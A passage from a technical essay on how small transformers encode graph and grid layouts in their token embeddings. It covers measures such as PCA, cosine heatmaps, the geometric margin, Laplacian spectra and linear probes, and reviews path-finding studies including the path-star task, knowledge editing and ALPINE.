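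A global map can also produce a curved plot. Suppose each row number *r* is written as *r* ones followed by 6 − *r* zeros, and each column number likewise. The squared distance between two of these 12-entry vectors equals the graph distance, even between opposite corners. Their principal components are still waves, and plotting the first wave across the rows against the second gives an arc. So an arc or a warped grid in a PCA plot shows that nearby cells have similar embeddings, but one must measure the distances between embeddings to find how far the similarity extends.

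### Cosine heatmaps and the geometric margin

A cosine heatmap leaves out the projection and displays all the similarities. It is a 49×49 grid of shaded squares, in which the square for cells *a* and *b* shows

cos(*a*, *b*) = *x*<sub>*a*</sub> · *x*<sub>*b*</sub> / (‖*x*<sub>*a*</sub>‖ ‖*x*<sub>*b*</sub>‖)

If the cells are in reading order, neighbours in the same row appear next to the diagonal, and neighbours in the same column form a second stripe seven squares away from it. The neighbours-only embedding produces only these stripes, while in the fading embedding weaker values surround them.

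Heatmaps need centring too. If the embeddings of 49 cells are mutually orthogonal unit vectors, adding the same unit vector, orthogonal to all of them, to each embedding raises the cosine between every pair from 0 to 0.5, although no cell has become more similar to its neighbours than to other cells.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues take a heatmap that resembles closeness over several steps as confirmation of a global geometry, but they don't take one with only sharp one-step stripes as evidence against it. The broad layout may be present along a few directions but hidden in the total by the many others that encode finer detail. In models with separate input and output matrices, they also found embeddings that zigzag, with neighbours pointing in nearly opposite directions and cells two steps apart close together. A reader who expects neighbours to be similar would miss the map in these embeddings,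 although they are highly organised.

Their "geometric margin" is an attempt to replace the visual impression with a number. They computed it for a small network without attention, in which the score for *v* as the neighbour of *u* is *f*(*u*)[*v*] = *x*<sub>*u*</sub><sup>T</sup>*Wx*<sub>*v*</sub>, where *W* is a learned middle matrix. *W* could act as a lookup table and do all the work. To prevent this, they rewrite it in terms of the embedding's own principal directions and delete every entry that links one direction to another. What remains can only stretch, shrink or flip each direction. For this reduced network, the margin is

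min<sub>*u*</sub> [ min<sub>*w* ∈ N(*u*)</sub> *f*(*u*)[*w*] − max<sub>*v* ∉ N(*u*)</sub> *f*(*u*)[*v*] ]

where N(*u*) is the set of *u*'s neighbours. The margin is positive only if every node gives each of its neighbours a higher score than any non-neighbour. In that case, the similarities between embeddings are enough to reconstruct the graph. A negative margin is inconclusive, because other values for the stretching might have worked, and a single badly placed node is enough to cause one.

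The margin strictly tests whether the embeddings encode the edges, but it does not test whether they encode anything beyond the edges. If plain inner products are used as scores and each cell's similarity to itself is excluded, the neighbours-only and fading embeddings both have a margin of 0.25. The coordinate embedding cannot have a positive margin under the original definition. Because it has only two directions, a target cell's score is a linear function of its row and column, so an interior cell's score as its own successor is the average of its four neighbours' scores. At least one neighbour must then score no higher than the cell itself, which is not its own neighbour. A perfect coordinate system therefore fails a test that an embedding with no long-range structure can pass. Noroozizadeh and colleagues rely on all their tests together for reasons like this.

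### Projection onto the graph's own eigenvectors

PCA lets the embeddings choose the directions. The alternative is to take the directions from the graph and ask how much of the embedding lies along them. They are the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian *L*, the matrix of node degrees minus the adjacency matrix. On the 7×7 lattice, the lowest eigenvector after the constant one can be written cos(π(*r* + ½)/7), where *r* is the row number, so it falls smoothly from the first row to the last. Its twin does the same for columns. Higher eigenvectors oscillate faster, and the highest is close to a chessboard pattern. If *e*<sub>*k*</sub> is the *k*th eigenvector, with length 1, its share of the centred embeddings is

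*s*<sub>*k*</sub> = ‖*X*<sup>T</sup>*e*<sub>*k*</sub>‖² / ‖*X*‖²

Random embeddings are spread evenly over the 48 non-constant eigenvectors, with about 2% on each. Noroozizadeh and colleagues plot a version of this measure, the unsquared length along each eigenvector relative to that along the first non-constant one, and compare it with how quickly the eigenvalues decrease. They treat a spectrum that is even more concentrated on the leading eigenvectors as the sign of a global geometry.

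Because these directions are fixed in advance, a high score is less likely to be due to chance. But the measure can detect only the graph that the researcher supplies. If a maze network's embeddings reflected how often each passage is open, the Laplacian of the full lattice would be a slight mismatch. On a square lattice, the row and column directions also share an eigenvalue, so the way the score divides between them is arbitrary, and it is safer to report the sum.

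Dirichlet energy compresses the whole spectrum into one number. It adds up the squared distances between the embeddings of neighbours:

*E* = Σ<sub>(*a*,*b*) ∈ edges</sub> ‖*x*<sub>*a*</sub> − *x*<sub>*b*</sub>‖² = tr(*X*<sup>T</sup>*LX*)

Low energy means that embeddings change little from one cell to the next. Shrinking all vectors also lowers the energy, and it is zero if every cell has the same embedding, so it needs to be divided by the total variance ‖*X*‖². The ratio is the average of the Laplacian's eigenvalues, weighted by the shares *s*<sub>*k*</sub>. On the 7×7 lattice it can range from 0.20 to 7.60.

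| | Random | Neighbours-only | Fading | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of embedding distance with graph distance | 0 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Variance in the first two principal components | 10% | 8% | 19% | 100% |
| Variance along the two lowest Laplacian eigenvectors | 4% | 7% | 18% | 99% |
| Dirichlet energy divided by variance | 3.50 | 2.67 | 1.95 | 0.21 |

Measured by correlation, the fading embedding looks much closer to the coordinate embedding than to the random one, but both variance measures suggest the opposite, since more than 80% of it lies outside the two directions that describe the lattice's overall shape. I would trust neither kind of measure alone, because local structure raises the correlation too much, and the variance shares fall when an embedding contains anything besides the map, such as a unique component that identifies each cell.

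Low energy can mislead too, because an embedding can score low without distinguishing every cell. An embedding that contains only the row number, with identical vectors for all seven cells in a row, also scores 0.21. One with a single vector for the top three rows and another for the bottom four scores 0.58, far below the fading embedding, which distinguishes all 49 cells.

### Linear probes for coordinates

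A linear probe tests whether coordinates can be read off the embeddings. To find the rows, it looks for weights *w* and a constant *b* that minimise

Σ<sub>*a*</sub> (*w* · *x*<sub>*a*</sub> + *b* − row(*a*))²

and its score is usually *R*², the share of the variation in row numbers that the fitted formula accounts for.

With 49 cells and 128 dimensions, this score is uninformative on the cells used for fitting. If the 49 uncentred vectors, which form the rows of *X*, are linearly independent, as random vectors almost always are, then the weights *w* = *X*<sup>T</sup>(*XX*<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>*y* reproduce any list *y* of 49 numbers exactly. *R*² would be 1 even if the cells' row numbers were shuffled, and an untrained network would score as well as a trained one.

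Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) mention this danger in a footnote to *From Kepler to Newton*. They probed a transformer of roughly GPT-2's size that another team had trained to predict the positions of planets. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins, with a separate token for each bin. The embeddings have 768 dimensions, far fewer than the number of tokens, so the probe could not fit arbitrary coordinates exactly. *R*² was about 0.86 for both coordinates. Liu and colleagues put the untrained value at about 0. A probe fitted to random vectors and scored on the same 7,000 tokens would average about 0.11, still well below 0.86.

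They nevertheless judged the map to be poor. When they passed the points of a circular orbit through the probe, the points came out as four fuzzy clouds, one for each quadrant, with the order inside each cloud largely lost. The map has the rough layout but lacks the local detail, which is the opposite of the fading embedding's weakness, and a single *R*² doesn't reveal either problem.

The probe's dimension matters more in their smaller experiments, which used 32-dimensional embeddings and vocabularies of 64 to 1,024 tokens. They report that smaller vocabularies give better maps, with 1 − *R*² growing as the vocabulary size to the power of 1.33. If they scored the probes on the tokens used for fitting, as their formula suggests, part of this trend comes from overfitting, because 32 weights can remove about half of the error on 64 tokens but only 3% on 1,024. Overfitting would explain a factor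 of about two between the smallest and largest vocabularies, but the reported power law implies a factor of about 40, so smaller vocabularies would still give better maps without it.

The standard remedy is to fit the probe on some cells and test it on others. With the random embedding, the probe's predictions for new cells are then no better than guessing the average row. The fading embedding still scores well on this test: when each cell's row is predicted by a probe fitted to the other 48 cells, using the smallest weights that fit them perfectly, *R*² is about 0.97. The left-out cell's vector resembles those of its neighbours, whose rows were used to fit the probe, so the probe only has to interpolate.

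Leaving out a whole region is a much harder test. Suppose the probe is fitted to rows 0 to 4 of the fading embedding and tested on rows 5 and 6. It places row 5 at 3 and row 6 at 2.5. The farther a cell is from the fitted region, the less its vector resembles those the probe was fitted to, and the prediction drifts back towards the average. On the coordinate embedding, the same probe would predict 5 and 6. Accurate predictions for held-out cells are therefore convincing evidence of a coordinate system only if the cells are held out in blocks.

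### Controls for a convincing claim

No measure is reliable on its own, but a few controls that need little compute rule out most of the errors described above. For networks with a few dozen place tokens, running all the controls would take little more compute than the original training runs.

- Shuffled labels. The shuffling behind the Mantel test works for any measure, as long as the researcher repeats the whole analysis each time, including any choice of layer, component or probe setting. This rules out a method that would find a map in anything. For probes, it is known as a control task, and the difference between the real and the shuffled score is more informative than the real score. Shuffling does not rule out effects of vector length.
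- An untrained model. The same network before training, with the same vocabulary and number of dimensions, should have no map in its token embeddings. If it scores above chance, the structure comes from the set-up. This would happen with the maze format that has separate tokens for row and column, if one added the two vectors to represent a cell.
- Held-out places. Testing on cells that the probe has not seen rules out memorisation by the probe. Testing on whole held-out regions also rules out interpolation between neighbours.
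- Several seeds. Training again from different random starting values rules out a lucky run. It also guards against selection, which is easy to overlook. Liu and colleagues, for instance, report the highest *R*² reached at any point in training for their small models. Runs should be compared by their tables of pairwise distances rather than entry by entry, since two networks can learn the same map in different orientations.
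- A co-occurrence baseline. The researcher counts how often each pair of tokens occurs together in the training text, uses a cell's row of counts as its vector, and applies the same measures. If these vectors score as well as the learned embeddings, there is no reason to credit the map to the transformer or to the task of finding routes.

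## Node embeddings that encode distance, and whether models navigate by them

With a good enough map in its embeddings, a network could find routes simply by moving to the neighbour closest to the goal at each step. A high score on the measures above doesn't show that a network does this. To test it, researchers need a network that has to navigate and a way to find out how it chooses the next step.

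### A rule for choosing the next node

Khona and colleagues tried this in February 2024 with graphs of 200 nodes. In one type, which they call a Bernoulli graph, the nodes have a fixed order and each node has a 5% chance of an edge to any later one, which makes about 1,000 one-way edges. The training data included every edge as a route of length one, and all the routes between some connected pairs of nodes (20% in the main experiments). The network then had to write out routes for pairs it had not seen.

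To find out how the network does this, the researchers reduced it to a single attention head with no further layers. Its embedding matrix also served as its unembedding. When this small network chose the next node, it attended mainly to two tokens, the goal and the current node, which suggested a rule that involves only those two. Let *x* be a node's token embedding and *W*<sub>V</sub> the head's value matrix, which determines what the head passes on from a token it attends to. The rule is:

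1. Compute *v*<sub>goal</sub> = *W*<sub>V</sub>*x*<sub>goal</sub> and *v*<sub>current</sub> = *W*<sub>V</sub>*x*<sub>current</sub>.
2. Add the two vectors.
3. Go to the node *n* with the largest inner product *x*<sub>*n*</sub> · (*v*<sub>goal</sub> + *v*<sub>current</sub>).

This rule leaves out the exact attention weights and all other tokens. It was still 99.8% accurate on 500 held-out start-goal pairs, compared with 99.6% for the network, a difference of one pair. On 2,000 held-out pairs, the rule and the network produced identical routes more than 75% of the time.

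The inner product with *v*<sub>current</sub> has to be high for nodes that the current node has an edge to, or the route would jump between unconnected nodes. The inner product with *v*<sub>goal</sub> can then rank these neighbours. A network has to learn both. The standard two-layer version learned to avoid non-existent edges first, and began to get much better at reaching the goal only from about the 200th training step.

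### Distance and the preference for short routes

Khona and colleagues found that the inner product *x*<sub>*n*</sub> · *v*<sub>goal</sub> was negatively correlated with the average length of the routes from *n* to the goal, with a fitted slope of −0.106 per step. They give no correlation coefficient in the text, so readers can't easily judge how closely individual nodes follow the line. Average route length also differs from graph distance, since a node with one direct route to the goal and many detours has a low graph distance but a high average.

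The correlation would explain why the two-layer network's routes in Bernoulli graphs were shorter on average than the actual routes between the same nodes. If two neighbours of the current node both lead to the goal, the one with shorter routes there tends to get the higher score.

It is unclear whether the network could have learned its preference for short routes from the training routes. If all routes between two nodes occur equally often, the most common next step is the neighbour with the most routes to the goal. In a Bernoulli graph, this neighbour tends to be far from the goal, because more nodes in between allow more routes. A network that reproduced these frequencies exactly and always took the likeliest step would therefore tend to take long routes. Some of the preference for short routes may come from the single edges in the training data, which always lead straight to the goal.

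The score is *x*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>T</sup>*W*<sub>V</sub>*x*<sub>goal</sub>, which isn't strictly the similarity of two token embeddings. *W*<sub>V</sub> is useful when edges are one-way, because a plain inner product is the same in both directions and could not encode that the goal is three steps from *n* but that no route leads back. However, the embeddings could then in principle be arbitrary, with the whole layout stored in *W*<sub>V</sub>.

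That seems unlikely here, because the network could handle all held-out pairs with only about 20 embedding dimensions. At that size, *W*<sub>V</sub> has 400 entries, fewer than the roughly 1,000 edges, while the 200 token embeddings have 4,000 entries in total. Most of the layout would therefore have to be in the embeddings. This argument doesn't work for the largest networks in the study, which had 64 dimensions and 4,096 entries in *W*<sub>V</sub>.

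The rule reproduces most of the small network's routes using only the distances encoded in its embeddings, which is good evidence that the network uses those distances. But a network with a single attention layer has hardly anywhere else to store a graph. A deeper network could also store it in the layers above the embeddings, so evidence from larger networks matters more.

### A lookup table or a map

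The contrast between a map and a lookup table is the subject of the paper by Noroozizadeh and colleagues, a preprint from October 2025 that later appeared at ICML 2026. In their notation, *f*(*u*)[*v*] is again the logit of *v* after *u*, and Φ(*u*) is the embedding of *u*. In its simplest form, associative memory is

*f*(*u*)[*v*] = Φ(*u*)<sup>T</sup> *W*<sub>assoc</sub> Φ(*v*), with *W*<sub>assoc</sub> = Σ<sub>(*a*,*b*) ∈ edges</sub> Φ(*a*)Φ(*b*)<sup>T</sup>

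If the embeddings are orthogonal unit vectors, substituting the sum gives one term (Φ(*u*) · Φ(*a*))(Φ(*b*) · Φ(*v*)) for each edge (*a*, *b*), which is 1 if *a* is *u* and *b* is *v*, and 0 otherwise. The logit is therefore 1 if there is an edge from *u* to *v* and 0 if there isn't, whether *v* is two steps away or two hundred. Swapping embeddings between nodes would leave the logits unchanged as long as the table changed to match.

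Geometric memory has no table:

*f*(*u*)[*v*] = Φ<sub>geom</sub>(*u*) · Φ<sub>geom</sub>(*v*)

The logit has to reflect closeness over several steps, so the embeddings of two nodes can be similar even if the nodes never occurred together in training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also accept looser versions in which the formula stretches or flips individual directions, as the geometric margin allows, or the arrangement is in a later layer instead of the token embeddings. In their own experiments, it was in the token embeddings.

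At 20 dimensions, the score in the 2024 rule is closer to the geometric kind, since its matrix is too small to store the edges and the embeddings can't be arbitrary. It looks like the associative formula because the matrix sits between the two embeddings.

### The path-star task

Noroozizadeh and colleagues wanted to find out which kind of memory a larger network relies on, so they needed a navigation task that is hard with a lookup table and easy with a map. They adapted a task that Bachmann and Nagarajan had designed to make next-token training fail. It uses a path-star graph, in which many separate arms start from a common root and never branch. The network is given a leaf, the last node of an arm, and has to write the route from the root to that leaf.

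The only decision is which arm to enter, because each node within an arm has exactly one possible successor. In the original version, the prompt lists the edges of a new graph each time. Networks quickly learn to copy each successor from the list, which they can do without using the leaf. The later nodes of the route then provide no training signal for the choice of arm, so the networks guess. Noroozizadeh and colleagues reproduced this failure in graphs with 2, 10 and 20 arms.

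Their own version uses an in-weights graph instead. There are two kinds of training example:

- An edge example consists of a node and one of its neighbours. These examples cover every edge, and in the main experiments they do so in both directions.
- A path example starts with a leaf and continues with the route to it from the root. In between are a few pause tokens, which have no content but give the network extra computation.

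The path examples cover only 75% of the leaves. For the remaining arms, the network is trained on each edge separately, and no training route passes through any of their nodes except the root. It therefore can't solve a test case by repeating part of a training route, as the networks in the 2024 experiments might have done.

The networks were standard transformers with twelve layers, embeddings of 384 dimensions (784 for the longest arms) and one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. The paper reports success on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, or 10,000 arms of five nodes each, plus the root. Guessing the arm at random would succeed once in 10,000 attempts. The trained transformers reached up to 100% accuracy on held-out leaves, and their lower scores were still far better than chance.

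Noroozizadeh and colleagues then computed the training loss only on the first node after the root, so training on later steps of the route could not help the network predict that first node. Accuracy on held-out leaves again reached up to 100%. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, did similarly well, so the ability doesn't depend on attention.

The evidence from other graphs is weaker. In a harder variant, every node after the root has two children until the leaves, so the network must choose at each step. The transformer did better than chance, but the task was much harder on entire branches from the root that had no training routes than on new leaves of familiar branches. Path-star graphs may therefore be close to a best case.

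### Why a map makes the choice easy

In an arm with nodes *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>5</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub> is next to the root and *a*<sub>5</sub> is the leaf. With a lookup table, the network can start at *a*<sub>5</sub> and look up one predecessor at a time, reaching *a*<sub>1</sub> after four lookups. The number of lookups grows with the length of the arm. Twelve layers could carry out four lookups in sequence, so the difficulty is learning to do this.

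If a network performs the first three lookups correctly but not the last, it outputs *a*<sub>2</sub>. This is as wrong as a random node, so the loss is no lower than if the network had learned none of the lookups. Only the complete chain lowers the loss, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect the time needed to find it to grow exponentially with the number of lookups. They haven't proved this for their task. Existing theoretical results mostly show that some function in a large class is hard to learn, not that a particular one is.

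Now suppose instead that all the nodes of an arm have similar embeddings. As an idealised example, give each arm *i* its own unit vector *z*<sub>*i*</sub>, and let *r* be a unit vector for the root, with all of these vectors at right angles to each other. The embedding of the arm's first node is *z*<sub>*i*</sub> + *r*, because it belongs to the arm and is next to the root. The other nodes of the arm have the embedding *z*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the root has *r*. When the network has read the leaf and the root, it can add their embeddings to get *z*<sub>*i*</sub> + *r* and compare the sum with every node:

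| Node | Embedding | Inner product with *z*<sub>*i*</sub> + *r* |
|---|---|---|
| First node of the right arm | *z*<sub>*i*</sub> + *r* | 2 |
| Any later node of the right arm | *z*<sub>*i*</sub> | 1 |
| First node of another arm | *z*<sub>*j*</sub> + *r* | 1 |
| The root | *r* | 1 |
| Any later node of another arm | *z*<sub>*j*</sub> | 0 |

A single comparison finds the right node, whether the arm has five nodes or fifty. This is essentially the rule from the one-layer network, with the leaf as the goal and the root as the current node. The network can learn the rule from the arms that have path examples, and the rule also works for the other arms if memorising their edges has arranged their nodes in the same way.

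With 10,000 arms, the vectors *z*<sub>*i*</sub> can't all be at right angles in 384 dimensions. But if they pointed in random directions, the wrong arm most similar to the right one would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with it, which is low enough to tell them apart easily. A trained network's embeddings are messier than these, and its layers may combine them in other ways.

The evidence for this arrangement is a heatmap comparing the embedding of each arm's leaf with that of every arm's first node. Pairs from the same arm, which lie on the diagonal, are visibly more similar than the rest. For an arm without path examples, these two nodes never occur together in a training example, so direct co-occurrence can't have made them similar. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found the same pattern after training on edges alone, so practice at finding routes isn't necessary for it.

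The heatmap is less informative about distance. It would look the same if each embedding contained only a label for the node's arm, like *z*<sub>*i*</sub> in the example, and nothing about the node's position along it. That label is enough to choose an arm. The large path-star graphs are therefore good evidence that embeddings can contain information about nodes several steps away, but they don't show that similarity decreases steadily with graph distance.

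### What happens when the embeddings can't change

A network with high accuracy and a clear diagonal might encode the arms in its embeddings but still find the first node by some other method. To test this, Noroozizadeh and colleagues repeated the path-star training with the token embeddings frozen at their random starting values, so that only the layers above them could learn. The network failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the training data and a search over training settings. With trainable embeddings, accuracy rose within a couple of thousand passes.

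Given this failure, the twelve layers evidently did not learn to chain lookups or build a usable map of their own from arbitrary embeddings, although the definition of geometric memory would have allowed such a map. For this task and this type of network, navigation requires some change that training makes to the token embeddings.

It is less certain that the frozen network fails because it lacks the map. For a graph of 50,000 nodes, the embedding matrix has about 19 million entries, nearly half of the network's parameters, so freezing it also removes a lot of capacity. The matrix is also the unembedding, so the network has to learn to match its output to arbitrary vectors. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that their networks are large enough to store the edges in a lookup table, but they give no edge accuracy for this experiment. If the frozen network had not even memorised the edges, its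 failure to find routes would be little evidence about chaining lookups. They describe the result as preliminary.

A more specific test would change only the map. In a trained network, one could take the part of a leaf's embedding that it shares with its own arm and swap in the corresponding part for another arm. If the network navigates by the map, it should then enter the other arm. If it instead looks up the leaf's predecessors, the lookup would more likely fail and give an arbitrary answer.

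Another experiment may have produced a map that the network can't use. On the large path-star graphs, transformers that saw each edge only in the direction away from the root failed to find routes from root to leaf or from leaf to root. On small graphs, however, a map formed even without the reversed edges. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that leaving out the reversed edges damages either the map or the network's ability to retrieve information from it. A leaf-by-first-node heatmap for the failed networks would help distinguish these explanations. A clear diagonal would show that the embeddings encode the arms even though the network can't find the routes.

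### Editing a fact in a structured memory

If many answers depend on one shared arrangement, changing a single fact should affect others too. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* using knowledge editing, which alters a trained network's weights to change its answer to one question. They placed 2,048 entities on three rings, each with its own random order. Each ring has eight relations, such as "two places clockwise" or "four places anticlockwise". A two-layer transformer learned to predict training sequences that alternate between entities and relations, like a walk around the rings.

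Before editing, the network recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts, depending on the ring. It also correctly answered 79% to 94% of questions that combined two relations in ways it had not seen. When Nishi and colleagues plotted the network's vectors for all entities, the points followed the order of a ring. These vectors are hidden states, not token embeddings, and are taken from the output of the second attention layer after the network has processed an entity and a relation.

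The main editing method, called ROME, makes a small change to one weight matrix in the middle of the network. Nishi and colleagues first used it to correct facts that the network had got wrong. On average, recall of the ring in question fell by about 22 percentage points, and accuracy on combined relations by about 30. They quantified the distortion by comparing the table *D* of distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

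*R* = ‖*D*<sub>after</sub> − *D*<sub>before</sub>‖ / ‖*D*<sub>before</sub>‖

Here ‖*D*‖ is the square root of the sum of *D*'s squared entries. More distorted networks were less accurate (*r*² = 0.905).

They also replaced correct facts with false ones. *R* averaged about 1.8 when the false answer was one place away from the true one on the ring, and about 28 when it was four places away. If these are plain ratios, the edits must have stretched the distances a great deal, because rearranging the entities without changing the overall size of the distances can't produce an *R* above √2. The values would be much less extreme if they were percentages, but nothing in the formula indicates that they are.

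Nishi and colleagues regard their results as strong evidence, though not formal proof, that the network uses the ring to answer questions and that damage to the ring therefore causes the errors. The link is less convincing because correcting a fact about one ring reduced recall on the other two by the same 22 points or so, although their orders are unrelated to the first. If the edit had distorted only one ring, we would expect recall on the others to fall less. All three rings may share the same few directions, since the vectors have only 24 dimensions. But the edit may instead have damaged the layer in general, and this damage may have separately distorted the ring and caused the wrong answers.

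Their test on a large language model leaves the same doubt. They edited Llama 3 8B to give answers about the order of the months that were wrong by one, two or three months. Larger errors distorted the ring of months in the hidden states more and also lowered the model's score on a general reasoning test that has little to do with the calendar. To separate the explanations, one could compare edits that change the weights by the same amount but distort the ring to different degrees.

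This evidence about the map in the token embeddings is indirect at best. ROME does not change the embedding matrix, so any layout in the token embeddings was still there when the model gave wrong answers. The experiments concern a later stage, after the network has combined the entity with a relation.

### Networks that find only familiar routes

Some networks trained on routes cannot find new ones. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that learn routes through a graph stored in their weights, and concluded from theory and experiments that next-token training has inherent limits in this task. According to Noroozizadeh and colleagues, the graphs had fewer than 500 nodes, and the networks could produce only routes, or parts of routes, that they had seen in training.

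*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), which uses a similar task, describes a graph with two tables. In the adjacency table, *A*(*i*, *k*) is 1 if there is an edge from *i* to *k*. In the reachability table, *R*(*t*, *k*) is 1 if some route leads from *k* to *t*. When the network is at *i* and its target is *t*, a good next node *k* needs a 1 in both. In the one-layer network, the inner products with *v*<sub>current</sub> and *v*<sub>goal</sub> cover the same two conditions, but they grade nodes by distance, while reachability is only yes or no.

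A network can learn from a training route that each node on the route can reach the target. It has to infer other cases by joining routes. If one training route leads from *a* to *b* and another from *b* to *c*, then *a* can reach *c*, even if no training route to *c* contains *a*. Wang and colleagues argue that learning this would increase the training loss. During training, *a* is never the correct next token when the target is *c*, so any probability the network gives to *a* is taken away from the correct token, even though *a* would be a good step.

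A network whose embeddings reflect distance would tend to make this inference anyway, because if *a* is close to *b* and *b* is close to *c*, then *a* is also fairly close to *c*. The negative result therefore suggests that the networks in *ALPINE* stored which nodes can reach which targets in something more like a lookup table. This leaves open why they would differ from the networks that succeeded.

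Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the training data explains the difference. By their account, the *ALPINE* networks saw only routes, whereas their own networks and those of Khona and colleagues also had to memorise single edges. This explanation is incomplete, because a route also contains edges, as pairs of consecutive nodes. But in a separate edge example, the network has to predict a neighbour without a target in the prompt to single one out, which might encourage it to learn which nodes are close in general. The explanation remains untested, because when Noroozizadeh and colleagues varied the edge examples on the path-star graphs, they always kept at least one direction. One could test it by training the same network on routes through a graph like those in *ALPINE*, once with edge examples and once without.

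Part of the disagreement may also be only apparent. In the main experiments of Khona and colleagues, a held-out pair of start and goal nodes is often not entirely new. Suppose ten other nodes can reach the start. Each forms a pair with the goal, and each pair had a 20% chance of being in the training data, with all its routes. The probability that at least one pair was included is about 89%, and some of its routes then pass through the start on the way to the goal. In such cases the training data already contains a suitable route as part of a longer one, and the *ALPINE* networks could also do this kind of task. The one-layer network's high accuracy is therefore compatible with the negative result, at least if its training data had the same composition.

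A different experiment in the 2024 study is harder to reconcile with it. Khona and colleagues arranged the nodes in ten layers, with edges only from one layer to the next, and trained networks on routes up to a certain length. They then tested pairs of nodes farther apart than any in training, so no training route could contain the answer. The networks were better at judging whether two nodes were connected when they wrote out the route step by step, and this advantage was larger when the training routes were shorter. The routes they wrote joined pieces of several training routes. Wang and colleagues found that their networks could not do this, and the training data again included every edge.

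## How next-token training on neighbours produces a map

On the path-star graphs, the leaf and the first node of an arm developed similar embeddings even when the network trained only on single edges. Such data contains no distances or coordinates, so the layout must come from how training uses the edges. For a network with no layers between its embedding and its unembedding, one can follow most of this process with a short formula and some counting.

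### How one prediction moves an embedding

In a network this small, the logit of *v* after *u* is the inner product *x*<sub>*u*</sub> · *y*<sub>*v*</sub>, where *x*<sub>*u*</sub> is the token embedding of *u* and *y*<sub>*v*</sub> is the output vector of *v*, its column in the unembedding. Let *q*(*v*|*u*) be how often *v* follows *u* in the training data, as a share of all the tokens that follow *u*, and let *p*(*v*|*u*) be the probability that the network currently gives to *v*. One step of gradient descent then changes the embedding of *u* by

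Δ*x*<sub>*u*</sub> = *η* Σ<sub>*v*</sub> (*q*(*v*|*u*) − *p*(*v*|*u*)) *y*<sub>*v*</sub>

where *η* is the learning rate. The embedding moves towards the output vectors of tokens that follow *u* more often than the network predicts, and away from those that follow it less often. Output vectors move in the same way towards the embeddings of the tokens that come before them.

Two tokens with the same successors therefore get nearly the same updates, so their embeddings become similar even if the tokens never occur together. The formula applies directly to the path in a maze puzzle, where one cell follows another. In the list of connections, a connector symbol separates the two cells, so the network has to use attention to retrieve the first cell before predicting the second. The update to the first cell's embedding then passes through the attention head's weight matrices, which the formula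 leaves out.

### Shared neighbours on a grid

Suppose each training example pairs a cell with one of its neighbours on a grid without walls. At the start, the network gives all tokens about the same probability, and the output vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. The first update moves an interior cell's embedding towards the average of its four neighbours' output vectors. The similarity between two of these averages depends only on how many neighbours the two cells share.

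For example, (2,2) and (3,3) touch diagonally and share two of their four neighbours, (2,3) and (3,2), so their cosine similarity is 0.5. Cells two steps apart in a straight line share only the cell between them, so their cosine is 0.25. Adjacent cells share no neighbours, so their cosine is 0. After this first step, a cell is no more similar to the cell next to it than to one on the far side of the grid.

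This is because every step on a grid coloured like a chessboard changes colour, so the neighbours of a white cell are all black and those of a black cell are all white. Subtracting the network's initial predictions makes the result slightly worse. On a 5×5 grid, it lowers the cosines between interior cells to 0.40 for diagonal pairs, 0.11 for straight-line pairs and −0.19 for adjacent pairs.

Embeddings like these reflect the layout but lack even the weakest of the four spatial structures, which is similarity between near neighbours. Weight tying, self-edges and longer contexts each change this.

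With weight tying, the output vectors are the embeddings, so each cell's embedding moves directly towards those of its neighbours. If the embeddings start out as orthogonal unit vectors and each step adds *ε* times the sum of the neighbours' embeddings, then after one step the inner product is 2*ε* for adjacent cells, 2*ε*² for diagonal ones and *ε*² for those two moves apart in a straight line. For small *ε*, adjacent cells are clearly the most similar. After *k* steps, cells up to 2*k* moves apart have positive inner products, so purely local updates can relate cells that never occur together.

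A self-edge is a training example in which a cell follows itself, which makes the cell one of its own successors. With self-edges, two adjacent cells share two of their five successors (the two cells themselves), the same number that diagonal cells share.

Longer contexts have a stronger effect. Suppose each embedding is used to predict the next two cells of a random walk, which moves to a randomly chosen neighbour at each step. The cell two steps ahead has the same colour as the starting cell, so the successors of adjacent cells now overlap. The table compares the cosines for interior cells of a large grid and omits the small correction for the initial predictions.

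| Training set-up | Adjacent | Diagonal | Two steps in a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next cell, separate matrices | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Next cell, weight tying, one step with *ε* = 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Next cell or itself, separate matrices | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Next two cells, separate matrices | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

If the walk never turns straight back, which is more like a maze route, the last row becomes 0.54, 0.46 and 0.30, so the value for adjacent cells is only slightly higher than the next. A transformer's loss at each position counts only the next token, but attention also carries gradient back to a cell's embedding from predictions several tokens later. A network trained on whole paths should therefore be closer to the last row than one trained on isolated edges.

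So the same grid can give different neighbourhoods in the embedding, depending on the network's design and the format of the training data. In all four cases, though, two cells have similar embeddings only if they are close on the grid.

### Co-occurrence as a matrix

Researchers on word embeddings had worked out what this kind of training stores long before anyone trained transformers on mazes. The best-known version of word2vec learns one vector for each word and one for each context word by telling real pairs of words from randomly drawn ones. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) recounts the central result, which Levy and Goldberg published in 2014. The loss is lowest when

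*x*<sub>*w*</sub> · *y*<sub>*c*</sub> = log [*P*(*w*, *c*) / (*P*(*w*)*P*(*c*))] − log *k*

where *k* is the number of random pairs per real pair. The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the word and the context. It is positive if the pair occurs more often than it would by chance and negative if it occurs less often. The proof needs enough dimensions for every inner product to vary independently, which *InfiniteWalk* (2020) gives as at least the number of words or contexts. Word embeddings usually have far fewer, but a maze network with 49 cells and 128 dimensions has more than enough.

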